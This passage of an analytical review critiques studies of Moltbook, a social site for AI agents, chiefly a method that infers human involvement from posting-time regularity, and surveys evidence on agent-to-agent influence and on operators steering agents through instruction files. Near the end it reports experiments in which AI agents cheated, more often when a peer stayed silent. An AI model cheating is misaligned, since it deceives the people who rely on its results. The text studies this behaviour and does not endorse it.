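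The declines are also hard to interpret, because all six topics declined. Li takes a decline of more than half as a sign that people had been sustaining a topic. Yet "my human" declined by more than half too, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions, which invited agents to "share something you helped your human with today". A topic's share can also fall because accounts post more about something else.

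The consciousness story shows that an irregular posting record proves little. Li traces the story to a January 28 post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of three Moltbook agents and their posting records, includes a post that matches this description, by an account called Dominus. The same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software must have posted the comments, although a person may have told it to.

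### Why agents post irregularly and people post regularly

An agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The average gap is then 4/p hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its check-ins has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li's method classifies as unclear. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three quarters of them. A post missing from the data has the same effect as one the agent chose not to write, so incomplete collection makes agents look less autonomous.

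Moltbook also changed the schedule during the study. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. Suppose an agent posted at every check for three days under the old schedule and three under the new one. It would have 18 gaps of four hours and 144 of 30 minutes, which gives a CoV of about 1.2. Li's method would class this agent as leaning human even though it followed the schedule exactly.

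Lewis lists other reasons an agent might act off schedule, such as a mention by another agent, a limit on how often it may post, a laptop shutting down, or an owner running out of paid computing. Lewis accepts that posting on the exact hour or half-hour, day and night for a week, is near-conclusive evidence of automation, but treats irregular posting as only weak evidence of a person.

Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular gaps between actions, and the typical gap was under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They took these bursts as a clear sign of automation. The studies differ partly because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, while Li used only posts and discarded gaps of under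 a second.

A regular schedule doesn't rule out human direction either. If someone sets a script to post the same advertisement every hour, the posting intervals will have a CoV of zero, and Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate a heartbeat. An owner can also write "preach Crustafarianism" into the file that defines an agent's personality, and the agent will then preach on schedule without further prompting. At best, timing indicates what triggered a post, so most of the attribution chain remains unresolved.

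One of Lewis's main cases, an account called eudaemon_0, illustrates this. It wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters each that were posted less than a millisecond apart, so its output was plainly automated. But *MoltGraph* (2026) lists it under the X handle of Moltbook's creator. That handle is linked to 2,328 agents and the next most common to four, which *MoltGraph* attributes to maintenance and testing. The account mostly posted about security between agents, and according to Lewis its job was to build a security tool for its user. Its posts may have been its own reaction to the site, promotion its owner wanted, or a by-product of its work, and their timing is consistent with all three.

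The daily rhythm of the whole site is better evidence of human involvement. Brach and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Still, an agent that runs on its owner's laptop will be active only during business hours if the laptop is on only then, even if the owner never asks it to post.

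### A cross-check that found no agreement

Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human involvement. One was the content of the posts, such as marketing language or announcements that a task was finished. The other was the kind of X account that owned the agent, such as one with no followers. Li expected both to correlate with irregular timing, but neither did (the association was 0.04 for each, on a scale from 0 to 1).

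Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, since a person can have an agent post advertisements on a schedule. But two good measures of human involvement should agree, and these do not. At most one of them can be a good measure, and the comparison gives no reason to think it is timing.

In a different analysis, Li did find a link between timing and content. Li grouped posts by the similarity of their text, and accounts with irregular timing dominated the spam groups, which included 118 identical posts offering to trade votes. But mass-produced copies are an odd sign of human involvement, because a simple script would produce exactly that.

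### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Without agreement from the other signals, Li relies mainly on a *natural experiment*, an outside event that affects some cases differently from others, much as a researcher's intervention would. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts were the ones people operated.

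The reset could have produced this result even if people had written none of the posts. Every agent needed a person to log it back in, so agents with attentive owners would return first. An owner may watch an agent closely without telling it what to write.

The outage could also have created the irregular timing. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except for one 44-hour gap, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. These average 4.54 hours with a standard deviation of 4.62, so the agent's CoV would be 1.02, just inside the range Li calls human. An identical agent that joined after the restart would have a CoV of zero. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap left by the outage. About two thirds of the accounts first posted after the study's first ten days, so they never had this gap. Accounts returning from before the shutdown would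 therefore look more irregular than the rest, whoever controlled them.

The paper also contradicts itself about which agents came back first after the shutdown. Li writes in one passage that people's agents returned first because someone had to log them in. In another, Li writes that 47.9% of accounts leaned autonomous from February 3 to 6 because scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. The shutdown can't test the method if either order counts as support for it. The comparison figure of 36.9% is also puzzling, since Li reports elsewhere that 54.8% of classifiable accounts were irregular.

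Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart, and a gap that long would raise the example agent's CoV to about 1.6. Yet Lewis quotes posts from February 1 and 2, within those 68 hours, and Li's data include 101 comments by the four busy accounts on February 2. Li notes that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

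Li's broad conclusion that people were behind much of the spectacle may still be right. The exposed database and the fabricated screenshots support it, and neither depends on timing. But the percentages don't reliably estimate how many agents acted on their own. To test the method, as Li suggests, researchers would need accounts whose prompting they already know. They could run 200 agents on Moltbook, choose 100 at random for daily human prompting, and check how often the timing method correctly identifies those 100.

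### Did the agents influence one another?

A post that no person wrote is not necessarily a product of emergent dynamics, which require agents to react to one another. Most evidence from Moltbook suggests that they did so only weakly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads and that 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

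Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describe agents' behaviour on Moltbook as "interaction without influence". Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later, and agents did not adapt to votes.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that rewards encourage posting, because agents, especially popular ones, wrote more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. But posts got more attention in the site's early days. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with any comments fell from 90% to 32% after February 5. An agent's most upvoted post would therefore tend to come early, leaving more posts after it even if upvotes had no effect.

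Feng and colleagues also found that later conflict was more likely in threads with early conflict. Contagion could explain this, but so could a divisive topic that provoked each agent separately. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found only a modest contagion effect. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only 30% of replies to negative content were negative, compared with 20% of all comments. Most replies were neutral, and there was little sign that negativity spread from one day to the next.

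Communities on Moltbook could also become more distinctive without any agent changing how it wrote. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight. Agents that stayed for ten weeks or more did not grow more similar to one another. Newcomers, however, already resembled the community they joined. Their average similarity to it was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another community chosen at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks rather than 3.4.

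This is the filtering process Nozick described, but it may include human direction. Owners write the hidden instructions that give an agent its interests, and those instructions may send it to a particular community. Li, Han and colleagues could see only the agents' public profiles, which explained about 6% of the variation in how well newcomers matched their communities.

Communities can also appear similar because the same agents post in several of them. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found a vocabulary overlap of 0.34 between communities, higher than on Reddit. When the analysis included only agents that posted in a single community, the overlap fell to 0.19, below Reddit's 0.25.

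*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for ideas that passed from agent to agent by searching posts for shared links, unusual names and identical ten-word strings. It found clusters that at first looked like successful spread, but in every case one or a few accounts had written most of the posts, and the cluster soon died out when they stopped. This pattern would be expected if those accounts were broadcasting a message that others ignored.

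The best case for influence is the spread of one rare word. On January 29, an agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, described *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to verify a saying of the Prophet. According to Lewis, eudaemon_0 adopted AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and applied *isnād* to checking whether software was safe. By February 8, other accounts had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. Over two thirds of these named no source, but among those that did, eudaemon_0 was credited 42 times as often as AI-Noon.

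Unrelated agents are unlikely to have come up with this use of *isnād* independently, and some of them said where they had found it. The finding is compatible with "interaction without influence", because one borrowed word would barely change a measure of an agent's writing as a whole. Although influence on Moltbook is weak, agents can influence one another, as the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments shows. Peers can also discourage cheating. In a randomised test reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 45% of agents running on a DeepSeek model cheated after a message from an honest peer, compared with 78% when the peer was silent.

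### Instructions that reached every agent

Sorting posts into "human" and "autonomous" leaves out the people who ran Moltbook. Agents regularly downloaded instructions from the site and followed them step by step. One edit to those instructions could redirect a large share of the agents at once, which made the crowd highly retargetable in Flint's terms.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to these files. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Daily posts fell by 48% after the site redesigned its checklist around March 1 and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Advice outside the checklist had much less effect. The instructions had long encouraged upvoting, but 97% of comments received no upvotes. After upvoting became an explicit step, the share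 of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

These comparisons have no control group, and several changes often happened together, so the effect of any one sentence is uncertain. But the drop in first-day activity is too large and too close to the new limit to be a coincidence. It is good evidence of steering because the site's operators chose to restrict new agents, and those agents then did less.

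Other results were probably not what the operators wanted. On February 25 they added a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became public, and relaxed the rules on following other agents. In the next week, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%.
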